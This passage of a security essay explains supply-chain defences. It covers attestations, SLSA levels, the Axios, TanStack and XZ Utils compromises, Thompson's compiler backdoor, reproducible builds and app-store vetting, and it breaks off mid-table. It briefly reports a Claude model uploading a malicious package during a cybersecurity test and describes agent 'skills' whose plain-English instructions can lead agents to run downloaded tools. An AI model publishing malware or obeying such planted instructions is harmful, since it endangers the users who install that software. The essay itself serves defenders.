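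The build service can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement about the artifact. The most common kind records *provenance*, meaning where the artifact came from and how it was made. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* lists the contents, including the exact version of the source code, the automated script that built the package, and the date of the entry in Sigstore's log. PyPI checks each attestation at upload and rejects any it can't verify (PyPI, 2024). It had found that many of the older signatures on its files were impossible to verify, so those can't have given anyone much protection.

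Adoption is growing but far from complete. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, that over 20% of the year's file uploads came through it, and that 17% of uploads included an attestation. Among npm packages that release new versions regularly, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* found it on only six of the 50 most-downloaded packages in April 2026. The two npm results are compatible because many heavily used packages are small, finished pieces of code that rarely get a new version, and an old version doesn't acquire an attestation later.

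Attestations also differ in how much a user can rely on them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades them by how the build was run. Build Level 1 requires only that a provenance record exists. At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted service, which signs the record so that an outsider can't produce one that names somebody else's project. Level 3 also isolates builds, so that one can't interfere with another and the code running in a build can't access the signing credentials.

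SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that at Level 2 the user trusts every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 the user trusts the platform that runs it. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2. Even Level 3 only covers whether the platform faithfully turned the source code into a package, so a package built from malicious source code would still have a valid attestation.

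### Axios: the attestation that was missing

Axios is a popular JavaScript package that programs use to fetch data over the web. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer as saying that the attacker posed as a company founder and tricked the maintainer into installing malware. The malware gave the attacker access to the maintainer's npm account. When users reported the problem, the attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account to delete their reports. npm removed the two versions just under three hours after the first one appeared.

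Datadog Security Labs found that the previous genuine version, 1.14.0, had come through trusted publishing. The attacker uploaded the malicious versions directly from the stolen account, so they had no attestation. An automated check could have detected the difference without examining any code. But according to VentureBeat (2026), npm has no rule that rejects a release for lacking the provenance that earlier releases had. Setting up trusted publishing also does not switch off the older ways of uploading.

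Users can apply such a rule themselves. PyPI's documentation suggests remembering which identity attested the first release and watching for changes, and snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes a file format that lets Python tools do this. For JavaScript, in November 2025 pnpm, an alternative to npm's package manager, added an optional setting that rejects any version with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested it and found it would have blocked both malicious versions of Axios.

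The warning was weak evidence that version 0.30.4 was malicious. The maintainers had published 0.30.3, a genuine update for people still using the old 0.30 series, by hand and without an attestation, and pnpm blocks both versions. Both came from the same account and neither had an attestation. The only difference Santos-Grueiro found in the public record was the account's email address, which the attacker had changed but could have left alone.

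This is a common problem. Of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 16 fail to install with the setting switched on, and 14 of those failures come from a single release, semver 6.3.1. It is a genuine security fix that a maintainer published by hand in 2023, and pnpm reports it as a possible takeover. An alternative is to compare each release only with earlier ones in the same series, but Santos-Grueiro found that this also lets some attacks through:

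| | Compared with all earlier versions | Compared within the same series |
|---|---|---|
| Popular packages that fail to install, of 1,000 | 16 | at least 2 |
| Recently updated packages that fail to install, of 997 | 76 | at least 31 |
| Malicious releases refused, of 41 | 17 | 14 |

The 41 malicious releases come from 12 attacks with stolen credentials. In seven of those attacks, the rule caught none of the releases because the packages had never had attestations that could go missing. Across a larger set of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had earlier evidence that a rule like this could use. That share could be from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns account for much of the data. As attestations become more common, a missing one will become a better warning.

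Attackers can also adapt. pnpm checks that evidence is present but not that it names the right project, so Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 refused releases past the rule by adding evidence of their own. A rule that required the evidence to name the project's own repository would be harder to satisfy, because the attacker would have to get inside the project's build.

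### TanStack: the attestation that was valid

On 11 May 2026, six weeks after the Axios attack, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. The malicious versions all appeared between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, and all had valid attestations. This appears to be part of the second wave of the campaign that Voss described. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* summarises the project's postmortem, which found that the attacker ran code inside TanStack's legitimate release build and used the build's permission to publish, without stealing any npm tokens.

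The attestations correctly recorded that a GitHub-hosted machine had run TanStack's release script from the expected branch of TanStack's repository. But an attestation doesn't record whether the maintainers intended to run all the code that ran, and on that day some of it was the attacker's. A user who checked for the right project, script and build service would have accepted all 84 files.

pnpm's rule would have accepted them as well, since the evidence was as strong as before. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious npm versions that attackers had published through a project's own trusted publisher, and TanStack's 84 probably make up most of them. getcommit.dev, a security vendor's blog, reports another case from 1 June, in which an attacker used a compromised GitHub account to have Red Hat's build system produce malware in 32 packages, again with valid provenance.

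Several news reports described TanStack's attestations as SLSA Level 3. SLSA's maintainers replied that the attestations were Level 2, and that a platform meeting Level 3 would have prevented this attack. They have an interest in saying so, but they give a specific reason. The attack depended on one build contaminating another and on code inside the build reaching the signing credentials, and Level 3 forbids both. Level 3 would not have fixed the unsafe settings that first let the attacker in, which SLSA doesn't assess.

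Both builds failed because the malware broke TanStack's own tests, yet new packages appeared on npm while the builds ran. This was a warning sign outside the attestations. SLSA's maintainers suggest that an alert for failed builds that coincide with new packages could have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outside researchers, who noticed it after about 20 minutes.

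### One step downstream: Grafana Labs

Twenty minutes was too late for Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the first malicious code on its build machines to 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the attacker began publishing. The code leaked passwords and other credentials. Grafana's engineers replaced the credentials they believed it had exposed, but missed one.

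Three days later an intruder used that credential to start copying all of the company's code repositories. On 15 May the intruder demanded a ransom to keep the code private. Grafana's security team learned of the demand the next morning and confirmed the break-in that evening. The company didn't pay. Most of its code was already public, but the private repositories also held internal documents and the names and email addresses of some business contacts.

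The intruder didn't reach customers' production systems. The review also states that nobody altered the codebase, although its timeline lists malicious changes that engineers later reversed. Mandiant, a security firm that Grafana hired to check its findings, found no evidence of tampering in the public repositories or those behind products that reach users. The intruder's changes were therefore probably confined to internal projects. Even so, Grafana froze its non-critical code for more than a week and scanned 1,200 repositories.

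If the intruder at Grafana had altered a product without anyone noticing, Grafana could have built and signed it in the ordinary way, just as SolarWinds did. Each company in a supply chain can honestly sign what it releases while passing on something harmful from the company before it.

### Does provenance create false assurance?

William Woodruff is an engineer whom PyPI thanks for work on both trusted publishing and attestations. In a blog post that LinuxBot excerpts in *Woodruff*, he warns that the "trust" in trusted publishing refers only to the link between a registry and a build service. It doesn't show whether a package is safe or good. PyPI's *Security model* likewise says that users must still decide whether to trust the project that an attestation names.

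People may mistake a green tick for a sign of safety. The reports that overstated TanStack's attestations as Level 3 are some evidence of this, because they came from people who write about security. This mistake also helps attackers, since malware with valid provenance may look safer than an honest volunteer's package that has none.

Defenders of provenance mostly agree that it can't show a package is safe. They value it because it narrows down what could have gone wrong, and deps.dev credits it with helping during the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, two malicious versions came through the project's own automated build, and two later ones came from someone using an old token that the project had forgotten to cancel. Attestations on the first two versions pointed investigators to the build, while the lack of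 them on the later two pointed to a stolen credential, which needed a different repair.

At TanStack, similarly, valid attestations made a stolen maintainer password an unlikely explanation and directed attention to the release build. Provenance helps people cleaning up after an attack more than it helps users deciding whether to install something. For those users, it can rule out an impostor without access to the project, and a sudden change in it is worth investigating, but they still have to judge the project and the security of its build.

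Some proposals would add a check that doesn't depend on the build. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog about JavaScript, proposes that a second maintainer approve each release of the most widely used packages, and argues that this would have stopped the Axios attack. This would be harder for the many packages with only one maintainer. npm now offers a weaker version, which holds a release until someone approves it with a second form of login. SLSA's maintainers also recommend having independent parties rebuild packages on their own machines. If someone had rebuilt TanStack's packages from the public source code, and the builds were reproducible, the clean files would not have matched the 84 on npm.

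## Can anyone prove that a program matches its source code?

Rebuilding a program from its source code requires a compiler, and someone may have tampered with it. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described how a compiler can insert a backdoor that keeps working after every trace of it is gone from the source code.

### A backdoor with no source code

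Thompson's target was the compiler for C, the language of Unix. The compiler is itself written in C, so the existing compiler has to compile each new version. Information can therefore pass from one compiled compiler to the next even after it has disappeared from the source code. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, a character that C programmers write as \v. Whoever first adds \v to the compiler has to spell out its numerical code, 11. They compile that version once and install it. From then on the source code can define \v as \v, without the number, because the installed compiler already translates it into 11 and passes that translation on to every later version.

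The backdoor uses the same trick. Thompson added a few lines that checked whether the compiler was compiling Unix's login program and, if so, inserted an extra password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen those lines, so he added more that checked whether the compiler was compiling itself and, if so, inserted both sets of lines into the result. (This requires code that can reproduce its own text.) He compiled this version, installed it and deleted his additions from the source code. Anyone who then used the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source code still got a compiler with the backdoor.

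Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", however much of its source code you read. He could have attacked other low-level tools, or even a processor's microcode, where a backdoor would be almost impossible to find. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

Thompson actually tried this on colleagues at Bell Labs, but accounts differ on whether they noticed. According to Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, nobody ever detected it. According to a set of notes called *Trusting Trust*, a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and someone in another department noticed the growth.

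### Compiling twice

David A. Wheeler's paper also describes a test for Thompson's attack, developed from an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. The tester needs a second compiler that is independent of the suspect one. This second compiler can be slow, and it can even be for a different type of computer.

Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code S, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the test runs as follows:

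1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the build is not repeatable and the tester has to fix that first.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile S with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will differ from A because T turns the same source code into different machine instructions, so compiling once isn't enough. But S specifies how the compiler should translate programs, so if A has not been tampered with, A and B must translate any program in the same way. Step 1 confirmed that A turns S into A, so B should then do the same, and C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, A inserts it when compiling S but B does not, so C will differ from A.

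The test works only if T can handle the version of the language that S uses, the settings that affect the output are the same, and the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. Above all, T and the computers used for the test must not contain anything that would tamper with S in the same way as A does. T may contain a backdoor aimed at some other program, since that would not affect the result.

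If C and A differ, either someone tampered with A or one of the assumptions failed, so false alarms are possible. A false all-clear is much harder for an attacker to produce, because it requires planting a matching backdoor in T or in the test equipment. Wheeler suggests making this even harder by choosing a T written by different people, or one much older than A, because its makers are unlikely to have prepared for a compiler that did not exist yet.

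*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) added a formal proof and extended the method to compilers built by a different compiler. The dissertation demonstrates the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large C compiler in everyday industrial use, and a small compiler with a deliberate backdoor.

The proof establishes that A corresponds to S, but not that S is harmless, so somebody still has to read S. The proof still helps, because experts can review source code far more easily than machine instructions. An attacker could put a self-perpetuating backdoor into one version's source code and remove it from the next version's, so it is safest to repeat the test for every release.

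Thompson's conclusion was therefore too strong. You don't have to write all your software yourself if you can find two compilers that nobody is likely to have corrupted in the same way. Most people won't run the test, but Wheeler expected widely trusted organisations to run it and publish the hashes. They could do this even for a company that keeps its source code secret, and users would then be trusting the testers.

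### Letting other people repeat the build

Reproducible builds extend this kind of comparison to ordinary software. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, instructions and tool versions gets an identical file. An outsider can then rebuild a package and compare its hash with that of the file users download. If intruders altered the file during the original build, as they did at SolarWinds, an uncompromised rebuild will give a different hash.

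Most builds need some work before this is possible. Many tools write the current date and time into the files they make. Others record the build folder or the operating system version, or include files in whatever order the disk lists them. These differences are harmless, but changing a single bit changes the hash, so a mismatched hash doesn't show whether the program also contains a harmful change. Developers avoid these differences by giving the tools a fixed date, sorting the file lists and keeping folder names out of the result.

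Debian, a volunteer-run operating system based on Linux, has worked on this for more than a decade. When one of its servers builds a package, it saves a record of the tools and their versions. A program called rebuilderd uses that record to recreate the environment, repeats the build and compares the result with the file Debian distributes. In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) counts five or six installations of rebuilderd that check Debian, and asks more people to set one up so that users don't have to put all their trust in Levsen.

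Some arithmetic shows why several rebuilders are better than one. Suppose there are three, and each has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control. (These are illustrative numbers.) If a user installs only packages for which all three report the same hash, and the three are independent, the attacker succeeds with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. If the user accepts agreement between any two, the probability is

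3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about one in 3,400. That is less safe, but a single broken rebuilder can no longer block every update.

As with dependencies, how much matching rebuilds prove depends on whether the rebuilders are independent. Three rebuilders who collude will agree on a bad file, and so will three honest ones who use the same corrupted compiler. Agreement among volunteers with different employers and hosting companies is stronger evidence than agreement among three servers in one data centre.

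Few users can apply a rule like this today. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) explain in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* that it requires signed attestations from each rebuilder and a package manager that checks them before installing anything, and that with few exceptions these don't exist yet. *Lila* (2026) describes a decentralised system for monitoring reproducibility, which would supply part of what is missing. For now, most users benefit only indirectly, because a rebuilder may notice a mismatch and report it.

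### How much software passes the test?

Levsen's figures for Debian are from May 2026. They give the share of packages that came out identical when rebuilt:

| Part of Debian | Packages for ordinary PCs | Packages that suit any type of machine |
|---|---|---|
| forky, the next release | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| trixie, the current release | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |
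| Newer software offered for trixie | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The low figure for security updates, which people install fastest, comes from a small number of packages. Only 15 sets of source code failed for ordinary PCs, against 803 in trixie as a whole. Users can check their own machines with debian-repro-status, a tool van Baal-Ilić announced on Debian's news page. In Levsen's example, 60 of the 2,268 packages on a computer were not reproducible.

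Debian has also started to enforce the standard. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) said in May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them. It also keeps out updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026), who wrote the announcement, added in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions. Packages that were already failing can stay for now. Levsen calls reaching 100% a political decision rather than a technical one, which seems right given that the project has already fixed more than 4,000 reproducibility bugs.

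Debian has strict rules for its packages, so its success might not carry over to larger collections with looser rules. Malka and colleagues tested this on the package collection of Nix, a package manager that builds each package in a closed environment containing only the components its recipe lists. They took 17 snapshots of the collection from 2017 to 2023, carried out 709,816 builds, which took 14,296 hours of computing, and compared the results with the files that Nix's own servers had made at the time. More than 99% of the packages still built. Excluding one bad snapshot, between 69% and 91% were identical to the original files, and the share generally rose over the years.

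In the bad snapshot, from June 2020, only 6% of the Python packages came out identical because an update to pip, the standard installer for Python packages, had changed how it prepared files. By April 2023 the figure was above 98%. Packages in Haskell, another programming language, stayed at around 60%. A single widely used tool can evidently break or restore reproducibility in thousands of packages at once, often without anyone intending it. In a sample of 100 changes that made a package reproducible, 93 contained no mention of reproducibility.

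Malka and colleagues also searched the mismatched files for common causes. They found a build date in 14.8% of them, and the causes they searched for together accounted for just under a fifth of the files. The rest are probably harmless too, but nobody has shown that, and a backdoor among them would not stand out.

Another limit of the Nix result is that the researchers downloaded each package's tools and source code from Nix's own servers to keep the experiment manageable. They showed only that each build step was repeatable if its inputs were right. If one of those servers had supplied a corrupted compiler, both builds would have used it and could have produced the same corrupted file.

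Google's OSS Rebuild, launched in July 2025, covers packages from npm, PyPI and crates.io whose maintainers may never have thought about reproducibility. It works out build instructions automatically, rebuilds the package and publishes an attestation if the result matches. Its results are not comparable with the Debian and Nix figures, because it removes some differences, such as those due to file compression, before comparing the files. This lets it cover packages that would fail a test that requires identical files. But Wheeler warns that it is extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an adversary may have put it there, so how far an attestation can be trusted depends heavily on which differences Google chooses to ignore.

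### Starting from 357 bytes

Rebuilders can avoid relying on an inherited compiler by making their own from almost nothing. *Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) starts with a tiny handwritten program that only turns typed digits into machine code. You use it to make a slightly more capable program, then an assembler (which translates short names for instructions into machine code), then a simple compiler, and eventually a modern compiler. Each step uses only tools from earlier steps. Developers call software that can be built this way *bootstrappable*.

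Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, reports that the developers of Guix, a system similar to Nix, have reduced the starting program to 357 bytes and that Nix is adapting their work. A patient expert can check a program that small by hand, but nobody could check a modern compiler that way. People usually have to trust a modern compiler because an earlier version of itself compiled it.

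However, reviewers have to read the source code of every tool along the way. The first program also needs a processor to run on, and usually an operating system, so Thompson's remark about microcode still applies. Even so, a compiler built this way would make a very good T for Wheeler's test.

A bootstrap can also let an attacker in through the source code it uses. Nix needs XZ Utils at an early stage, because many projects use it to compress the source code they distribute. In 2024 the version Nix used had a backdoor.

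### XZ Utils: how a stranger became the maintainer

Lasse Collin had looked after XZ Utils since 2009, mostly alone. On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began posting on the project's mailing list and sending in small, useful changes. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed what happened next from 1,020 code changes and 307 messages. In May and June 2022 other accounts, probably fake, pressured Collin on the mailing list by complaining that the project was poorly maintained and needed more maintainers.

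Jia Tan gained permission to change the code directly that year, and during 2023 did most of the routine work, including translations and automated tests. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) dates the first release Jia Tan controlled to March 2023. In January 2024 the project's website moved to a page Jia Tan controlled.

In June 2023 another newcomer contributed a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts. The feature was meant to bring a small gain in speed, and the backdoor later relied on it. Przymus and Durieux could not establish whether the newcomer was part of the attack.

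Jia Tan split the backdoor into two parts. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as two compressed test files. A compression project needs odd and damaged files for testing, so unreadable data there didn't look suspicious. The other part was an altered build script that appeared only in the release archive. Open-source maintainers traditionally publish each version as an archive and often add ready-made scripts that aren't in the repository, so differences between the two are normal.

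When a distribution built version 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 from the archive, the altered script checked whether the build was producing a package for Debian, Red Hat or a related system on an ordinary 64-bit PC. If so, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to liblzma, the part of XZ Utils that other programs use.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines. Systemd's library depends on liblzma. The backdoor got into the OpenSSH server through this chain of dependencies and replaced a function that checks RSA signatures. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

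The attack failed because it slowed logins enough to be noticed. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, saw that logins on some Debian test machines used too much processor time, and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma. He first suspected that someone had broken into Debian, then realised that XZ Utils itself was the source. He published his findings on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then, most distributions that had adopted the new versions had put them only in pre-release systems.

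### Would reproducible builds have caught it?

The usual check would have missed the backdoor. A rebuilder starts from the same source files that Debian used, and those came from Jia Tan's archive. The rebuild would have produced the same backdoored library with the same hash. Malka found that XZ Utils rebuilt identically in each of the 17 Nix snapshots. A match would correctly have shown that nobody had tampered with the file on Debian's build servers.

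To catch the altered script, someone had to compare the archive with the repository. A simple comparison gives too many false alarms, because honest maintainers routinely add files to their archives. The PostgreSQL project, which develops the database Freund works on, avoids this by making its archive reproducible, so anyone can regenerate it from the repository and compare hashes. But a project's maintainer has to set this up, and at XZ Utils the maintainer making the releases was the attacker.

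Malka proposes a test that distributions can run without the maintainer's help. They build the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then compare the compiled results. When Malka tried this on Nix with a clean version of XZ Utils, the two libraries were identical. They were also identical with the backdoored version, because the script adds the backdoor only to builds for Debian or Red Hat. The libraries differed, at 258 and 210 kilobytes, only after Malka changed a setting to make the build look like one for Red Hat. The test would probably have worked on Debian, where the backdoor did activate.

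Comparing builds would not have exposed the test files, because they were in the public repository. If Jia Tan had put the altered script there too, both builds would have contained the backdoor and matched. Jia Tan had the access to do this, and presumably held back because other people follow changes to the repository. At best, then, reproducible builds would have forced the attacker to put the script where someone might read it. Even then, it is far from certain that anyone would have objected, since nobody had asked why version 5.6.0 contained test files that none of its tests used.

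*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* weighs the causes about right. It names the handover of control, which recurs in other attacks, as the root cause, and lists the release file that nobody could reproduce only as a contributing factor.

Another method is to compare each compiled version of a program with the previous one and look for malicious changes. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on liblzma with GPT-5, an AI model from OpenAI. GPT-5 summarised the differences between version 5.4.7 and the backdoored 5.6.0, and correctly classified them as malicious. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, classified the changes as harmless when it used its own summaries, but as malicious when it used GPT-5's. Because the method doesn't need source code, it could also help customers of companies like SolarWinds. However, the XZ backdoor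 was already famous by then, and GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of it. A backdoor that nobody has yet described would be a fairer test.

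## What do app stores, extension shops and model hubs check?

Few users will rebuild a program or compare two versions of it, so most rely on the platform they download from to check it. Some platforms vet each submission and reject those that fail. Others are *open catalogues*, where anyone can publish immediately and staff remove bad items after someone reports them.

| Platform | Before publication | After publication | Who can publish |
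|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play (phone apps) | Automated analysis, some human review | Google removes apps and can disable them on phones | Developers who have identified themselves to Google |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | Automated checks, some human review | Google removes extensions, and Chrome disables malware | Anyone who pays a small fee |
| Firefox Add-ons (browser extensions) | Automated checks, plus human review of recommended extensions | Reviewers can examine any extension, and Firefox can block it | Anyone with an account |
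| Visual Studio Marketplace (extensions for code editors) | Virus scan and a trial run on an isolated machine | Microsoft removes extensions, and the editor uninstalls them | Anyone with an account |
| PyPI (Python packages) | No review of the code | Staff freeze or remove reported packages | Anyone with an account |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | No review | Scanners add warnings, and staff disable bad repositories | Anyone, including under a pseudonym |
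| ClawHub (add-ons for AI agents) | Virus scan, since February 2026 | The site hides items that several users report | Anyone whose GitHub account is at least a week old |
| F-Droid (open-source phone apps) | Reviewers inspect the source code, then F-Droid builds the app | F-Droid removes apps that break its rules | Anyone whose source code is public |

Google Play, the Chrome Web Store, the Visual Studio Marketplace and F-Droid vet what they publish, although the vetting may be entirely automatic. PyPI, npm and Hugging Face are open catalogues. Firefox's extension shop is in between, because it usually publishes ordinary extensions after automated checks, and a person may or may not review them later.

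Holterhoff (2026), in *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service*, writes that package registries originally let anyone publish and gave each name to the first person to claim it. Users had to judge packages for themselves from download counts and the maintainer's reputation. The registries have since added checks, but mostly on who is publishing. Holterhoff points out that verifying a publisher's identity is much easier than verifying that the code is safe.

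### Scanners and add-ons for AI agents

Several platforms rely on antivirus scanning, which works best on malware that somebody has seen before. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) searched VirusTotal, a site that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, for the 5,647 Chrome extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had never received 95% of them. Another 3% had been submitted, but no antivirus program had flagged them. Only about 1% had been flagged as malicious. The programs might have flagged some of the missing extensions if somebody had submitted them, but the lack of a warning on such a site is still weak evidence that an extension is safe.

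Add-ons for AI agents are even harder to scan. OpenClaw is a program that lets an AI model act on the user's computer, and ClawHub is its marketplace for *skills*, which are folders of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts. An instruction such as "download this tool and run it first" is ordinary English, so an antivirus program has nothing to match it against. ClawHub therefore began scanning in February 2026 with a VirusTotal service that uses an AI model to read a skill and summarise what it does. OpenClaw warned at the time that a clean scan did not mean a skill was safe.

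The official registry for MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, checks that publishers control the account or web domain they name. It leaves code scanning to the registries that host the code, such as npm and PyPI. Anyone can publish on those, so a user who assumes that the official registry has vetted its entries may be relying on a check that nobody carried out.

Publishers now include AI agents. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that one of its Claude models had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test.

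### Why extensions are easy to turn against their users

Browser extensions can do a lot of harm because they work inside the pages people visit. Each extension includes a file called a *manifest* that lists the permissions it requests. Ad blockers and password managers have a legitimate use for access to every website, but that access also lets them read what the user types, including on a bank's website.

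Chrome installs new versions of an extension automatically, without telling the user. It asks for consent again only if the new version requests permissions that require a new warning. Anyone who gains control of an extension with broad permissions can therefore send malicious code to all its users without any of them clicking on anything. Editor extensions are riskier in one respect. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's popular code editor, they run with the same permissions as the editor and can access the programmer's files.

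There are three common ways for control to pass into the wrong hands, and each has a well-documented case.

The Great Suspender, a browser extension that saved memory by unloading unused tabs, had more than two million users when its maintainer sold it to an undisclosed buyer in June 2020. The new owner published a version on the Chrome Web Store that did not match the code in the public repository. In February 2021, Google removed the extension as malware and disabled it in people's browsers, and some users lost their suspended tabs. Users had chosen to trust the old maintainer, and the browser did not notify them that the extension had a new owner.

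Cyberhaven, an American company that sells software to stop data leaks, lost control of its Chrome extension in December 2024. By its own account, an employee received an email that appeared to come from Google and threatened to remove the extension for breaking a rule. The employee followed a link to a genuine Google page and gave an outside application permission to publish extensions on the company's behalf. The attacker never needed the employee's password, so two-step login did not help. The attacker submitted a malicious version, which passed the Chrome Web Store's usual review. That version was live for about 25 hours over Christmas and could steal login sessions from the browsers of about 400,000 users. Investigators later connected the campaign to more than 30 other extensions.

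A third group of attackers built the extensions themselves and waited before making them malicious. In December 2025 Koi Security described five such extensions with about 300,000 users in total. Three had worked normally since 2018 or 2019. In mid-2024 an update made all five check a server every hour for new code to run. The best known, Clean Master, had Google's badges for featured extensions and verified publishers.

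Clean Master probably deserved its badges when it received them. A reviewer can only judge the version submitted, and an automatic update may replace it within a week. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, therefore has its staff review every new version of the extensions it recommends. That is expensive, so the programme covers only a small part of the shop. The verified badge on the Visual Studio Marketplace shows only that the publisher controls a particular web domain and has been in good standing for at least six months, and a patient attacker can meet both conditions.

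### How long bad extensions stay in the shop

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, studied extensions that contained malware, broke the store's rules or had a security flaw. They found that these extensions stay in the store for years and have affected almost 350 million users. Techzine's *Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store* attributes 280 million of those users to malware and 63 million to rule-breaking, and flawed extensions account for the small remainder. These totals add up each extension's users, so a person with two bad extensions counts twice.

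Extensions with malware stayed in the store for 380 days on average, and those with a security flaw for 1,248 days, according to AdGuard's *Google is failing miserably at weeding out bad extensions, new research indicates*. AdGuard sells an ad blocker and has disputes with Google, but the figures are from the study by Hsu and colleagues. Harmless extensions lasted 1,152 days, so a known flaw didn't shorten an extension's time in the store. Google replied that less than 1% of extensions contain malware. Both that and the 280 million figure can be true, because a few bad extensions can have very many users.

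Moreno and colleagues could examine Google's decisions more closely because Google publishes a label giving its reason for taking an extension down. They visited the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions. By the end, 52% of these were gone. Google, rather than the developer, had removed 79% of the missing extensions, or roughly 150,000, mostly for violations such as spam and duplicate wallpapers. Half of the extensions labelled as malware had stayed up for more than 282 days after the offending version was released. Google removed only 13% of extensions within a month even for the type of violation it handled fastest.

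This median of 282 days is compatible with Hsu and colleagues' average of 380, since a few extensions that survive for many years pull an average up. Both studies cover only malware that Google let into the store and eventually caught. Nobody outside Google knows how much malware its reviewers reject at the start, and it could be a lot.

One reason for the delays seems to be that the store doesn't make good use of its past decisions. Moreno and colleagues compared how extensions behave and found 17,021 still in the store that were extremely similar to ones Google had already taken down. Such near-copies made up 86% of all the offending extensions they identified. About 11% of those still in the store came from publishers who had broken the rules before, although Google's policy is to suspend repeat offenders. Some of the 17,021 will be innocent, because attackers also copy legitimate extensions,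 which then resemble the malware.

The labels were inconsistent too. In one group of about 2,500 nearly identical wallpaper extensions, Google had labelled 829 as policy violations, 899 as minor policy violations and 822 as malware. The researchers found no meaningful difference in behaviour in a random sample. They also reported 23 empty extensions published from Google's corporate accounts, which the store removed soon afterwards.

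The store did much better with wallpaper extensions as a whole. In June 2021 Google banned publishing multiple extensions that do almost the same thing, and it has since removed nearly all of those in the largest groups. Moreno and colleagues suspect this was easy because most had "wallpaper" or "new tab" in their names. Malware authors don't give their extensions names that identify them as malware, and they also adapt to new technical rules. Google promoted its latest extension format partly as a security improvement, but 40% of the malware already used it, a higher share than in any other group of removed extensions.

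When one shop removes an extension, another may keep offering it. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) found 11 malicious extensions on Microsoft's Edge shop that Google had already removed from its own. These extensions had almost 134,000 users and stayed on Edge for another 551 days on average. Edge and Chrome run the same kind of extension, so Microsoft could have found all 11 by checking which extensions Google had removed.

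PyPI's response times look far shorter than Chrome's, but they are counted from when somebody reports a package, whereas Chrome's are counted from when the extension is published. Holterhoff reports that PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, two thirds of them within four hours, and that staff can freeze a suspicious project while they investigate. A package that nobody reports can stay up much longer. For example, a fake Rust package called finch-rust was on crates.io for ten days.

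Removing a malicious package within a few hours can still be too slow, because automated systems fetch the newest version as soon as it appears. A compromised release of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to AI models, had more than 119,000 downloads in the few hours before PyPI removed it. npm now lets organisations refuse any package version younger than a set age. This works as long as somebody else examines new releases during the wait.

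### Are harmful apps slower to leave Google Play?

*A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, USENIX Security 2022) found that harmful apps lasted 77 days on average on Google Play and 34 days on other companies' stores, even though Google Play is the largest app store and has the most money and staff. The study used data from January 2019 to February 2020, from 11.7 million phones whose owners had installed a Norton security app. It counted apps with aggressive advertising as harmful, as well as malware.

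Results for individual stores rest on the 2.46 million phones for which the researchers could tell where an app had come from:

| Store | Average time a harmful app lasted | Share gone by the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 77.6 days | 91.4% |
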